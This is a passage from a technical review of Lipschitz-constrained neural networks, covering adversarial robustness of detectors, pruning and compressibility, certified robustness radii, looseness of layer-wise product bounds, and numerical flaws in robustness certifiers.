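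More recently, Lébé and colleagues trained SSD and SLipSSD on Pascal VOC images attacked with a Euclidean budget of 1, then tested both models against attacks with a budget of 5. Training used only the two PGD attacks. The last column shows SLipSSD without adversarial training.

| Attack | Adversarial training only | Both | Lipschitz limits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 61.2 | 65.1 |
| PGD on labels (used in training) | 16.8 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
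| PGD on box positions (used in training) | 33.3 | 31.9 | 7.2 |
| DAG (mislabels objects) | 15.1 | 20.3 | 0.7 |
| Fabrication (invents objects) | 32.6 | 36.2 | 8.3 |
| Vanishing (erases objects) | 33.1 | 34.7 | 7.3 |
| Mislabelling | 38.4 | 53.7 | 13.6 |

Adversarial training alone did far better against attacks than these Lipschitz limits alone, and scored nearly the same on clean images. Adding the limits to adversarial training lowered the score by three points on clean images and by up to four on the attacks used in training, but raised it on all four attacks not used in training. The 15-point gain that the paper highlights was on the mislabelling attack. The gains on the other three were between 1.6 and 5.2 points.

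This pattern makes sense because adversarial training prepares a network for particular attacks, whereas a Lipschitz limit restricts its response to any small change. But all six attacks use gradients and limit the perturbation's Euclidean norm, so the "unseen" ones differ from the training attacks mainly in their goal. An attack that limits the $\ell_\infty$ norm instead, or one that uses no gradients, would be a harder test of whether the benefit extends to new attacks.

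## Can constrained networks be pruned as far?

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero so that the network needs less memory or computation. Graf and colleagues pruned the same 50 CIFAR-100 models to see whether networks with small weight norms can also do without many of their weights. They used global magnitude pruning, which ranks all the weights in a model by absolute value, regardless of layer, and zeroes a chosen share of them, starting with the smallest. They did not retrain the models afterwards.

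Removing up to 15% of the weights barely lowered the median test accuracy of either the constrained or the unconstrained models. Beyond that, the constrained models lost accuracy sooner. To keep a median accuracy of 46%, one can remove 20% of the weights from the constrained models and 30% from the unconstrained ones. To keep 45%, one can remove 30% and 40%, respectively.

These thresholds probably understate the difference, because the two groups had different accuracies before pruning. In the runs used to set the operating point, the unconstrained model had a test accuracy of 46% and the constrained one 48%. If the median accuracies of the 25 models were similar to these, the unconstrained models lost almost no accuracy when 30% of their weights were pruned, while the constrained ones lost about two percentage points at 20%.

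Pruning the first 15% of weights would do little harm to almost any network. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve around zero, the smallest 15% in magnitude contribute only about 0.2% of the sum of all squared weights, and the smallest 40% about 3.5%. All these pruning levels are also modest by the standards of pruning research. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, cite earlier work in which networks lost more than 90% of their connections with no noticeable drop in accuracy. Such methods usually train the network further during or after pruning, whereas the result of Graf and colleagues covers only how much a finished model can lose without further training.

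### Why small norms do not mean few weights

Layers with the same Lipschitz constant can differ in how many weights they need. One layer with four inputs and four outputs might be the identity matrix, with four weights of 1 and twelve of 0. Another layer of the same size might have sixteen weights of 0.5 or −0.5, arranged so that the rows are perpendicular. Both leave every distance unchanged, so both have a Lipschitz constant of 1. But the first needs only four weights, while the second uses all sixteen, and magnitude pruning can't rank them because their magnitudes are equal. Conversely, a layer with a single non-zero weight of 100 is as sparse as a working layer can be, but has a Lipschitz constant of 100.

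Graf and colleagues call the two kinds of compressibility complementary but do not explain why the constrained models tolerate less pruning. One possible reason is that a Lipschitz limit also caps every weight, since no entry of a matrix can exceed its largest singular value. A strong overall response from a layer then has to come from many moderate weights instead of a few large ones, so the layer's smallest weights matter more.

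The distance constraint could have a similar effect. If a group of weights has barely moved during training, the projection returns it to its random starting values rather than to zero. Those values contain nothing learned from the data, but the rest of the network has adapted to them, so deleting them still disturbs the output.

A third possibility is that more images lie near a decision boundary in the constrained models, which misclassify 36% of their training images, so a small disturbance would change more predictions. Comparing how much of each model's total squared weight is in the smallest 20% of its weights would help separate this explanation from the first two.

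### Measuring distance from zero

A pruned model may no longer meet the limits it was trained under. As pruning removes more weights, a layer's distance from its initial weights approaches the norm of those initial weights, which Graf and colleagues say is typically above the limit of 70. A rough calculation also gives norms above 70 for a layer of 3 by 3 filters with random weights scaled to a Lipschitz constant of 0.8. The group norm is about 75 with 64 channels and about 600 with 512, the smallest and largest widths in a standard ResNet18.

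They therefore suggest measuring the distance from zero for networks that will be pruned, which is possible because their capacity bound allows any fixed reference. Deleting a weight reduces the norm of its group, so pruning could then only reduce the distance. The projection would also help, since it would set the least important groups exactly to zero during training.

This suggestion is untested. A randomly initialized layer of 512 channels would start far outside a limit of 70 around zero, so the limit would have to be looser or the starting weights much smaller. It is unclear how either change would affect accuracy.

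### Pruning can raise a Lipschitz constant

Pruning can also break the Lipschitz limit. The matrix from an earlier example, with rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 when divided by $\sqrt2$. Deleting its negative weight raises the constant to about 1.14, because that weight had been cancelling part of the effect of the positive ones. If the same thing happened in each of 18 layers in a chain, the product bound would rise about elevenfold.

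Pruning can't increase a matrix's Lipschitz constant if the matrix has no negative entries, or if pruning removes an entire row or column. Removing a row deletes one coordinate of the output, which can't increase the distance between two output vectors. The constant can increase when pruning removes individual weights that were cancelling the effects of others.

There is a limit to the damage. If $D$ holds the deleted weights, then

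$$\|W-D\|_2\le\|W\|_2+\|D\|_2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the largest singular value. Magnitude pruning deletes small weights, so $D$ is usually small at first. Suppose every layer in the earlier example of eight residual blocks goes from 0.8 to 0.85. Each block's limit rises from 1.64 to 1.72, and the network's bound from about 52 to about 77. A robustness guarantee calculated before pruning would then be too generous by almost half. The remedy is to recompute every layer's constant after pruning, which takes little time. The same inequality covers quantization, which rounds weights to a coarser set of values, with the rounding errors in place of the deleted weights.

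Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, seem to contradict this. They study control policies that learn by trial and error and must cope with an attacker who alters what they observe. Their theorem replaces each layer's Lipschitz constant with a looser upper bound,

$$\min\left\{\|W\|_F,\ \sqrt{\|W\|_1\,\|W\|_\infty}\right\},$$

where $\|W\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, $\|W\|_1$ the largest column sum of absolute values and $\|W\|_\infty$ the largest row sum. All three ignore signs, so deleting a weight can never raise them. In the example above, this bound falls from 1.41 to 1.22 while the true constant rises from 1 to 1.14. Both statements are correct, but the theorem shows only that a pessimistic guarantee becomes less pessimistic. It does not show that the pruned policy is harder to attack, although the paper draws that conclusion.

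The looser bound would also be a poor substitute in a constrained network. For a 64 by 64 orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same absolute value, it gives 8 instead of 1. The experiments by Pedley and colleagues gave better results than the theorem guarantees. On three simulated robot tasks, moderate pruning raised certified robustness by up to 25% while keeping at least 95% of the original performance.

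A robustness guarantee can also carry over between a network and its pruned version without a comparison of their Lipschitz constants. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) prunes a network to make it easier to analyse. If no logit differs between the two versions by more than $\tau$ for any permitted perturbation of an image, then the correct class's lead over the other classes differs by at most $2\tau$. So if the pruned network provably keeps a lead above $2\tau$ under every permitted perturbation, the original network is robust at that image too. The same argument applies from the original to the pruned network. If $\tau$ is 0.2, a guaranteed lead of 0.5 in the original leaves at least 0.1 in the pruned network. The hard part is proving that $\tau$ holds for every perturbed image, not just the clean one.

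### Structured compressibility and dominant directions

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero. This saves memory, but the scattered zeros give little speedup on ordinary hardware. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or filters, which leaves a smaller network that runs faster. Replacing a weight matrix with one of lower rank has a similar benefit.

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, ask what happens to robustness when a network becomes suitable for structured compression. They call a list of numbers $\theta$ $(q,k,\epsilon)$-compressible if keeping only its $k$ largest entries, $\theta_k$, loses at most a share $\epsilon$ of its norm:

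$$\frac{\|\theta-\theta_k\|_q}{\|\theta\|_q}\le\epsilon .$$

For the list 6, 3, 0.5, 0.5 with $q=1$ and $k=2$, the two small entries add up to 1 out of a total of 10, so $\epsilon=0.1$. The spread $\beta$ measures how unequal the large entries are. The second entry is half the first, so $\beta=0.5$.

The list can hold different things. If it contains the sum of absolute weights in each row of a layer, compressibility means that a few neurons dominate and the others can go. If it contains the layer's singular values, compressibility means that a low-rank matrix is a good replacement. For the second case, with $q=1$ and a layer of $h$ inputs and $h$ outputs, the paper proves

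$$\sqrt{\frac{1-h\epsilon^2}{k}}\;\|W\|_F\;\le\;\|W\|_2\;\le\;\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta}\,\frac{\sqrt h}{k}\,\|W\|_F .$$

The paper builds its robustness bound on the right-hand inequality, but an upper bound can grow while the quantity it bounds stays the same. The left-hand inequality, from the appendix, gives a lower bound, which shows that the effect is real. For example, suppose two layers each have four singular values and a Frobenius norm of 2. If the singular values are 1, 1, 1, 1, then $k=4$ and the lower bound is 1. If they are 2, 0, 0, 0, then $k=1$ and the lower bound is 2. In both cases the lower bound equals the true Lipschitz constant. The layer that is easier to compress therefore stretches some differences between inputs twice as much, even though both layers have the same Frobenius norm.

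An attacker can use those few dominant directions. The features of a photograph are usually spread over many directions, so only part of the image gets the strongest amplification. A perturbation can point entirely along the strongest direction and become large relative to the image after one layer. Barsbey and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a single hidden layer of 400 neurons. They penalized the sum of the layer's singular values to make it more compressible, while holding its Frobenius norm fixed. As the penalty grew, accuracy under attack fell sharply, and successful perturbations aligned more closely with the dominant directions and changed the internal features more.

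The same idea applies to rows under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, where robustness depends on the largest row sum of absolute weights. This sum grows when a few rows hold most of the total. For a fixed Euclidean length, sparsity within a row lowers its sum. A row of length 1 has an absolute sum of 1 if it has a single non-zero weight, but 2 if it has four equal weights. Unstructured sparsity may therefore improve robustness in cases where structured sparsity reduces it. In the experiments, a penalty on individual weights offset the harm from dominant rows under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but not the harm from dominant singular values under Euclidean attacks.

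### How large the effect is

The clearest numbers come from Barsbey and colleagues, who fine-tuned two vision transformers with a penalty that concentrates the weights in fewer rows. They trained Swin Transformer to recognize house numbers (SVHN) and ViT to classify CIFAR10 images, and attacked both with a self-adjusting version of PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255. The table gives accuracy in percent for models that the penalty has made easier to prune, before any pruning.

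| Strength of the penalty | 0 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, no attack | 88.9 | 87.7 | 88.7 | 88.0 | 88.1 | 87.5 |
| Swin, under attack | 38.4 | 36.0 | 35.7 | 32.6 | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| ViT, no attack | 92.0 | 92.6 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 87.3 | 82.9 |
| ViT, under attack | 38.3 | 36.2 | 36.9 | 21.9 | 12.3 | 11.1 |

Swin's accuracy on clean images hardly changed, while its accuracy under attack fell by more than three quarters, so testing on clean images alone would have missed the damage. Mild penalties did little harm, and in some convolutional networks they slightly improved robustness before stronger ones reduced it. A standard row penalty also shrinks the weights overall, and at low strength the benefit of shrinking them can outweigh the harm from concentrating them.

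Adversarial training made the networks more robust overall, but the more compressible ones still did worse under attacks with the usual budgets of 8/255 and a Euclidean length of 0.5. The weakness also carried over when a network trained on CIFAR-100 supplied the features for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Universal adversarial examples, single perturbations that fool a network on many different images, were also more effective against the more compressible networks. Raising the Frobenius norm without concentrating the weights made networks easier to attack image by image, but did not make universal examples more effective.

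These results seem to show the same trade-off as the pruning comparison of Graf and colleagues. Their limits on amplification produced networks that tolerate less pruning, and here a push towards prunable networks increased amplification. The two findings are linked because a fully connected layer with Frobenius norm $F$ and Lipschitz limit $s$ needs at least $F^2/s^2$ non-zero singular values. If $F=4$, a limit of 2 allows a matrix of rank 4, but a limit of 0.8 requires a rank of at least 25. A tight limit therefore rules out the most compressible matrices, unless the layer's Frobenius norm also shrinks.

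The link is only suggestive, because Graf and colleagues pruned individual weights rather than rows or ranks and did not report their models' singular values. It does show that the harm described by Barsbey and colleagues arises during training. Deleting rows from a trained network can't raise a layer's Lipschitz constant, but training the network to tolerate their removal may already have raised it.

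### Pruning with further training

Researchers can usually remove far more weights if they retrain the network after pruning, but robustness doesn't always recover along with accuracy. Barsbey and colleagues removed filters from an adversarially trained ResNet18 and retrained it on CIFAR10. As they removed more filters, accuracy under attack fell much faster than accuracy on clean images, even when retraining also used attacked images.

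They also found that a network trained to be compressible kept its accuracy much better at high pruning rates than an ordinary adversarially trained network, but never reached the accuracy of the ordinary network before pruning, with or without an attack. Removing the same share of norm from each layer, instead of the same share of filters, helped, as did penalizing differences in size among the largest 5% of filters during training.

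Feng and colleagues show that an extremely sparse network can also have limited weight norms if the limit applies while the sparse network is still training. They pruned adversarially trained networks to 90% and 95% sparsity, removing the weights whose removal would least change the loss on attacked images. While training the remaining weights, they penalized the logarithm of each layer's squared Frobenius norm. Two earlier methods, HYDRA and MAD, also choose weights by their importance under attack. The table gives accuracy in percent for a wide residual network on CIFAR10 under AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255.

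| Share of weights removed | HYDRA | MAD | Feng and colleagues, no norm penalty | Feng and colleagues, with norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49.2 | 49.5 | 49.9 | 54.1 |
| 95% | 47.5 | 47.6 | 45.6 | 53.5 |

Networks without the penalty lost four points when sparsity rose from 90% to 95%, while networks with it lost about half a point. On clean images, the penalized networks scored 89.6% and 84.9%.

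The paper attributes the benefit to the condition number, the ratio of a layer's largest to its smallest singular value. It argues that moderate pruning helps by lowering the Lipschitz constant, while extreme pruning pushes some singular values towards zero and makes the ratio very large. But a layer with singular values of 1 and 0.001 has a condition number of 1,000 and still never increases the distance between two inputs. A high ratio is harmful only if the useful part of the image lies along directions with small singular values and the perturbation along directions with large ones. The penalty limits the total size of the weights and doesn't directly raise the smallest singular value. The condition number did stay lower in the penalized networks, but the experiment is better evidence that controlling norms during pruning helps than that the condition number explains why.

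It is less certain that the pruned networks are more robust than unpruned ones. Feng and colleagues report that accuracy under PGD rose from 68.7% without pruning to 72.8% at 90% sparsity. In their main results, accuracy is 57.6% for the same architecture, attack and sparsity. The two experiments may have used different forms of adversarial training, but Feng and colleagues do not reconcile the figures.

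Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adversarial Pruning* that the complicated designs of robust pruning methods prevent fair comparison, and they re-evaluated existing methods on a common benchmark. Barsbey and colleagues interpret recent benchmarks, including this one, as showing that these methods have only marginal benefits over pruning by weight size. They also examined two successful methods for removing filters and found that both produced smaller layer norms than ordinary filter pruning, although neither is designed to. They consider moderate pruning combined with quantization or distillation (training a small network to imitate a large one) the most promising approach for practical use.

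Experiments that prune or quantize certified networks and then recompute the guarantees seem to be scarce. Orthogonal layers are hard to prune because all their singular values are 1, so they have no weak directions to drop. Brau and colleagues explain that many of these layers calculate their weights from free parameters, as the equilibrium networks described earlier do, so the Lipschitz limit holds for any parameter values. Pruning the free parameters would therefore preserve the guarantee, but the calculated weights might not contain any zeros. Pruning the calculated weights directly would produce zeros but break the orthogonality.

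### Does pruning harm some classes more than others?

Pruning can damage a network's accuracy on particular classes while leaving its overall accuracy almost unchanged. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) traces this finding to Sara Hooker and others, who showed that most of the lost accuracy in pruned image classifiers falls on a small set of classes and unusual examples. Later work linked the damage to gradient size and distance from the decision boundary, and proved that some distortion between classes is inherent to pruning, even when all classes are equally common.

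Part of the damage can also come from the pruning method. *Input-Layer Starvation* studies small networks that detect intrusions in data from connected devices. Removing the same share of weights from every layer damaged some classes badly. Most of this damage was avoidable because it came from removing too many weights from the first layer, which is small in these networks. Large image networks have thousands of weights in their first layer, and standard implementations often don't prune it.

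Heavy pruning seems to damage the same classes consistently. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that in a vision transformer with 90% of its weights removed, most of the differences between classes were real and not noise. Magnitude pruning and Wanda, which also takes into account how active each weight's input is, damaged largely the same classes, with a rank correlation of 0.81. At 70% sparsity the differences were small. Further training without pruning changed the accuracy of individual classes about as much (a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points) as the pruning that followed (5.7).

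Language models show less of a pattern. *As easy as PIE* (2025) looked at the texts on which pruned and unpruned models disagree. Each class's share of these texts roughly matched its share of the data, except in the most frequent classes.

Graf and colleagues did not count predictions per class after pruning. They removed far fewer weights than the studies that found clear class effects, so ordinary networks would probably show little change at their pruning rates. The constrained models may change more, because their predictions are already uneven and they lose accuracy earlier. If the classes they favour are also furthest from a decision boundary, pruning would add to the bias, since images of the other classes would change label first. Counting the 50 models' predictions per class again after removing 20% and 40% of their weights would show whether this happens, without any new training.

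## What can a layer-wise Lipschitz bound prove?

Attacks give only an upper estimate of robustness, but a Lipschitz bound can guarantee a minimum. If we know how fast the logits can change, we can calculate a distance within which every possible attack must fail. For the constrained models of Graf and colleagues, this distance is tiny.

### From the logit gap to a certified radius

Take a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most $L$, and an image on which the top class leads the runner-up by a logit gap of $g$. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $r$, the vector of logits moves by at most $Lr$. The prediction changes only if some rival class catches up with the leader. The shortest way to close a gap of 1 is to lower the leader's logit by 0.5 and raise the rival's by 0.5, which moves the logit vector by $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2}=1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. Lowering the leader's logit alone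 would take a movement of 1. Closing a gap of $g$ therefore takes a movement of at least $g/\sqrt2$, and the prediction cannot change as long as

$$r<\frac{g}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With a gap of 2, it is 1.41 if $L=1$ and 0.141 if $L=10$.

The factor of $\sqrt2$ is specific to the Euclidean norm. Brau and colleagues give a general form, where the factor is 2 if changes to both the image and the logits are measured in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, because every logit can then move by the full amount at once. A Euclidean certificate also covers $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but only small ones. On a 32 by 32 colour image, a radius of 0.141 rules out attacks that change each value by up to about 0.0025, or two thirds of a step on the 0 to 255 scale.

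A separate constant for each pair of classes can give a larger radius. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, bound how fast the difference between the logits of the predicted class $y$ and each rival $i$ can change. If $L_{yi}$ is that bound, the certified radius is

$$\min_{i\ne y}\frac{z_y-z_i}{L_{yi}} .$$

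This helps when two classes have similar weight vectors in the final layer, since their logits then tend to rise and fall together. For a final layer with the two weight vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$, the radius is three times as large as with the simpler formula. The change makes no difference for the models of Graf and colleagues, because every pair of weight vectors in their fixed classifier is as far apart as the simpler formula allows.

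The certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. The calculation uses the predicted class rather than the true one, so a misclassified image also gets a certified radius. If a network with $L=1$ mistakes a cat for a dog with a gap of 2, it makes the same mistake on every image within 1.41 of that one. The constrained ResNet18 mislabels 52% of the CIFAR-100 test images, so its certified robust accuracy, which counts only correct predictions, can't exceed 48% at any radius.

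An image with a small certified radius may still be hard to attack. The radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary only if the gap shrinks at the maximum rate along the whole shortest path to it. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, which are designed to meet this condition.

Randomized smoothing, the method behind the class-wise certificates discussed earlier, needs far more computation than a Lipschitz certificate. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) notes that smoothing can require up to 100,000 noisy copies of each image and is usually run with an error rate of about 0.1%.

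Smoothing also relies on a Lipschitz constant, but it doesn't constrain the layers. Suppose we add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and convert each class's share of the votes into a score with the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. Brau and colleagues explain that each score then has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, whatever the original network. The difference between two scores therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most $2/\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.25$ and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the certified radius is 0.32.

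### The guarantee for the CIFAR-100 models

Graf and colleagues did not calculate certified radii, but their published figures allow a rough estimate. This estimate is illustrative because it treats every layer as having the median constant, 0.80 for the constrained ResNet18 and 2.17 for the unconstrained one. The network has a first convolution, eight residual blocks of two layers each, and the fixed classifier. For a layer constant of $s$, the bound is $1+s^2$ for each of the five blocks whose shortcuts leave the input unchanged and $\sqrt2+s^2$ for each of the three that halve the resolution. Typical logit gaps are not available, so the table uses the margins from the capacity calculation.

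| | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Each of the five ordinary blocks | 1.64 | 5.71 |
| Each of the three blocks that halve the resolution | 2.05 | 6.12 |
| Fixed classifier | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| Product bound | 83 | 3.0 million |
| Assumed logit gap | 1.0 | 23.4 |
| Certified radius | 0.0085 | 0.0000054 |

The limits enlarge the certified radius almost 1,600-fold, to 0.0085, but this is still far too small to be useful. It covers a one-step change on the 0 to 255 scale in at most four of an image's 3,072 values. The usual benchmark radius for small colour images is 36/255, or 0.141. The constrained model would need a logit gap of about 16.5 to reach that radius with a product bound of 83.

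Even this estimate of the radius may be too high. If the first convolution's limit were 2.0, as in the earlier example run, the product bound would be 207 and the radius 0.0034. The estimate also assumes that the network receives pixel values between 0 and 1. Many programs first divide these values by their standard deviation, roughly a quarter, which would make the radius about four times smaller.

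A limit below 1 on every layer thus does not make a residual network 1-Lipschitz, because of the shortcuts. Even if every branch had a constant of zero, the three $\sqrt2$ shortcuts, the first convolution and the classifier would give a bound of about 2.3. For a gap of 1 to certify the benchmark radius, the network's bound would have to be at most 5, which requires a limit of about 0.46 per layer. Such a limit would probably also shrink the gaps and reduce accuracy.

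The 11-layer plain network has no shortcuts, so it avoids the problem they cause, but its operating point limits the Lipschitz constant to 1.8 per layer. Across its ten convolutions, these limits multiply to about 357, and its overlapping pooling windows can raise the bound further. With the margin of 10 from its capacity calculation, the certified radius is at most 0.02.

### Why the product bound is loose

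The true distances to the boundary could be much larger than these radii, because the product bound assumes that the worst directions of all the layers line up. *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the network may never reach this worst case: inactive neurons, biases, and layers that stretch some directions much more than others.

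The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far larger than the network's true constant because it doesn't account for inactive neurons, which output zero however large their weights are. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 1,000, applies ReLU, multiplies by −1,000 and applies ReLU again. The second ReLU never receives a positive number, so the output is always zero. The network's true Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, while the product bound is 1,000,000.

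Biases affect a network's true Lipschitz constant because they determine which neurons are active at the same time. Kuang and colleagues construct a network that adds up ReLU units with alternating signs. With 100 units and suitable biases, the units switch on one by one and nearly cancel, so the true constant is 1. Other biases can raise it to 50 with the same weights. The product bound depends only on the weights, so it is 100 in both cases. The models of Graf and colleagues have no biases, so their bounds can't be loose for this reason.

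In the earlier example of two layers that undo each other, the bound was 4 and the true constant was 1 because each layer stretches some directions more than others. A multiple of an orthogonal matrix stretches all directions equally. If every layer has this form, each one stretches its input by its full constant, so the product of the layers' constants equals the true constant.

Kuang and colleagues prove a converse for a chain of square linear layers that together leave every input unchanged. The product bound of such a chain equals the true constant of 1 only if each layer stretches all directions equally, because the layers before the last must together undo its effect. If the last layer stretches one direction by 2 and another by 0.5, the earlier layers must together stretch the second direction by 2, so the bound is at least 2 × 2 = 4.

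Nonlinear functions can make the product bound too large. ReLU, for example, can block a change that an orthogonal layer has passed on in full. For a network with two linear layers, no biases and the absolute value in place of ReLU, Kuang and colleagues show that the bound exceeds the true Lipschitz constant by a factor of at most the first layer's condition number, if that layer has full rank. The bound is therefore exact if the first layer is orthogonal.

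Shortcuts are a further source of looseness. The rule for a residual block adds the constants of the shortcut and the branch, as if both always pushed the output in the same direction. Fazlyab and colleagues replace this rule with one that takes account of how the two interact. For a block $h(x)=Hx+G\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, their bound is

$$\left\|H+\tfrac12GW\right\|+\tfrac12\|G\|\,\|W\| ,$$

where the norms are largest singular values. It is never larger than the usual bound of $\|H\|+\|G\|\|W\|$. Take a block with a single number as input, $H=1$, $W=0.8$ and $G=-0.8$. The usual bound is 1.64. The new one is $0.68+0.32=1$, which is the true constant, since the branch only ever works against the shortcut. For eight such blocks in a row, the usual bound is 52 and the true constant is still 1. If $G$ is $+0.8$ instead, both bounds give 1.64 and both are exact.

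A tighter bound might therefore raise the certified radii of the constrained models without retraining. The bound would have to be about 17 times smaller than the product bound to certify the benchmark radius at a gap of 1.

In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) compared the product bound for ordinary networks with the steepest slope they found at any training example, which is a lower bound on the true constant. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet, the two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The product bound was already around $10^{27}$ before training. The gap was much smaller for shallow networks.

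Near the data, the true Lipschitz constant seems to be close to the lower bound. On a toy problem with three classes of points in a plane, the steepest slope at a training point was 136, and the product bound was 389. A search over a million points across the whole input region found a maximum slope of 144. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh also blended the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes. The slopes at these blends were higher than at ordinary images, but less than twice as high.

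A lower limit can't replace the product bound in a certificate, because a steeper spot that the search missed could make the guarantee false. These measurements only show how much robustness a certificate might fail to prove.

### Making the bound tight through training

Kuang and colleagues trained networks for which the product bound is accurate, rather than looking for a better way to analyse finished networks. They added 0.01 times the product of the layers' largest singular values to the training loss. To check the result, they searched for the pairs of inputs that the network stretches apart most, which gives a lower limit on the true Lipschitz constant. The table shows averages for networks trained on MNIST handwritten digits.

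| | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 187 | 5.69 |
| Largest stretch found | 59.0 | 5.18 |
| Ratio of the two | 3.18 | 1.10 |
| Test error | 1.70% | 1.41% |
| Error under a PGD attack of length 0.5 | 13.0% | 4.9% |

The penalty reduced the true Lipschitz constant at least tenfold, since the new upper bound is less than a tenth of the old lower bound. It also brought the upper bound to within about 10% of the true value. With an upper bound of 5.69, a logit gap of 1.14 certifies a radius of 0.141, and a gap of 4.0 certifies a radius of 0.5.

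Kuang and colleagues propose that, because the penalty depends only on each layer's largest singular value, training can raise all the others without increasing the penalty until they approach the largest. The layer then stretches most directions about equally. The measured singular values fit this explanation, as they cluster near the maximum in the penalized networks.

A hard cap like the one Graf and colleagues used also lets the smaller singular values grow, so the singular values within each of their layers may have become more equal too, but they did not report the full set. Even when each layer's singular values are all equal, the shortcuts in a residual network can keep its bound loose.

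The result is strongest for small networks on easy data. In most of their experiments, Kuang and colleagues used sine and cosine functions instead of ReLU, partly because the biases can then be absorbed into the weights. In deeper networks, the penalty mattered more than the choice of function, but ReLU gave the loosest bounds and the worst fit. On a second dataset, which describes iris flowers by four measurements, the penalty cut the bound from 179 to 5.84, and the search found a stretch of almost exactly that size. Test accuracy rose from 93.3% to 96.7%, but this is a difference of only one flower in a test set of 30.

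Networks designed to be 1-Lipschitz fix the bound in advance. Brau and colleagues compare one with an ordinary ResNet-56 on a single CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet-56 has a logit gap of 10.2, but the gap falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. The 1-Lipschitz network has a gap of only about 0.34, 30 times smaller, but its prediction provably stays the same within a distance of about 0.24, more than three times as far.

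A tighter bound could not certify the ResNet-56 on this image beyond a radius of 0.07, because the decision boundary is that close. The gap falls by 10.2 over that distance, which implies a true Lipschitz constant of at least 103. For the constrained models of Graf and colleagues, it is unclear how much of the weakness comes from the bound and how much from the network. Strong attacks on the same images would help to separate the two, because they would put an upper limit on the certified radii.

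### Errors in computing the certificate

The guarantee is proved for exact arithmetic, but the program that computes the Lipschitz constant may get it wrong. If the computed constant is too small, the certified radius is too large.

Power iteration, the usual way to find a layer's largest singular value, has this fault. It starts with a random vector $v$ and repeatedly replaces it with $A^{\top}Av$, which turns it towards the direction that the matrix $A$ stretches most. The estimate is the factor by which $A$ stretches the current vector. No vector is stretched by more than the largest singular value, so the estimate approaches the true value from below. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) uses Gram iteration, which approaches the true value from above. Gram iteration repeatedly replaces the matrix with $A^{\top}A$,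 takes the Frobenius norm, and undoes the squaring with square roots.

The matrix from the first section, with rows $(3,0)$ and $(4,5)$, has a largest singular value of 6.7082. Here are the estimates from both methods, with power iteration starting from $(1,0)$:

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0000 | 7.0711 |
| 1 | 6.6717 | 6.7288 |
| 2 | 6.7077 | 6.7083 |

Power iteration can also fail completely. If it starts from $(1,-1)$, which is perpendicular to the most stretched direction, the estimate stays at 2.24 forever in exact arithmetic. A random starting vector makes this unlikely.

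Graf and colleagues measured the constants of their trained convolutions with power iteration, which is reasonable for comparing models, but a certificate would need upper bounds. Small errors also compound across layers. If every constant in the illustration were 1% higher, the constrained model's product bound would be about 7% higher.

Tobler and colleagues found worse problems in the certifier that Klas Leino and others released with *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. One was a mistake in its power iteration that affected layers with very small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. This left the predictions and the product bound essentially unchanged, but the program calculated far too small a Lipschitz constant and reported a certified robust accuracy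 of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. They then found successful attacks within that radius for 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set.

The program also certified any image whose logits were all equal, at any radius, even though the gap between them is zero and the certified radius should therefore be zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such images, and Tobler and colleagues found some for all three networks they tried. Rounding could also turn the computed Lipschitz constant of a network with tiny weights into exactly zero, which makes the certified radius infinite.

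These flaws are in the program, not the theorem. Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier that uses exact fractions and Gram iteration, and used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the code meets its specification. On an MNIST network trained for certification, the new program certified 95.74% of test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the old one. Attacks showed that the true share of robust images could be at most 1.72 percentage points higher. Computing the constants took 20 minutes for a network trained on pictures of clothing and hours for one trained on CIFAR10. After that, certifying each image takes about 8 milliseconds.

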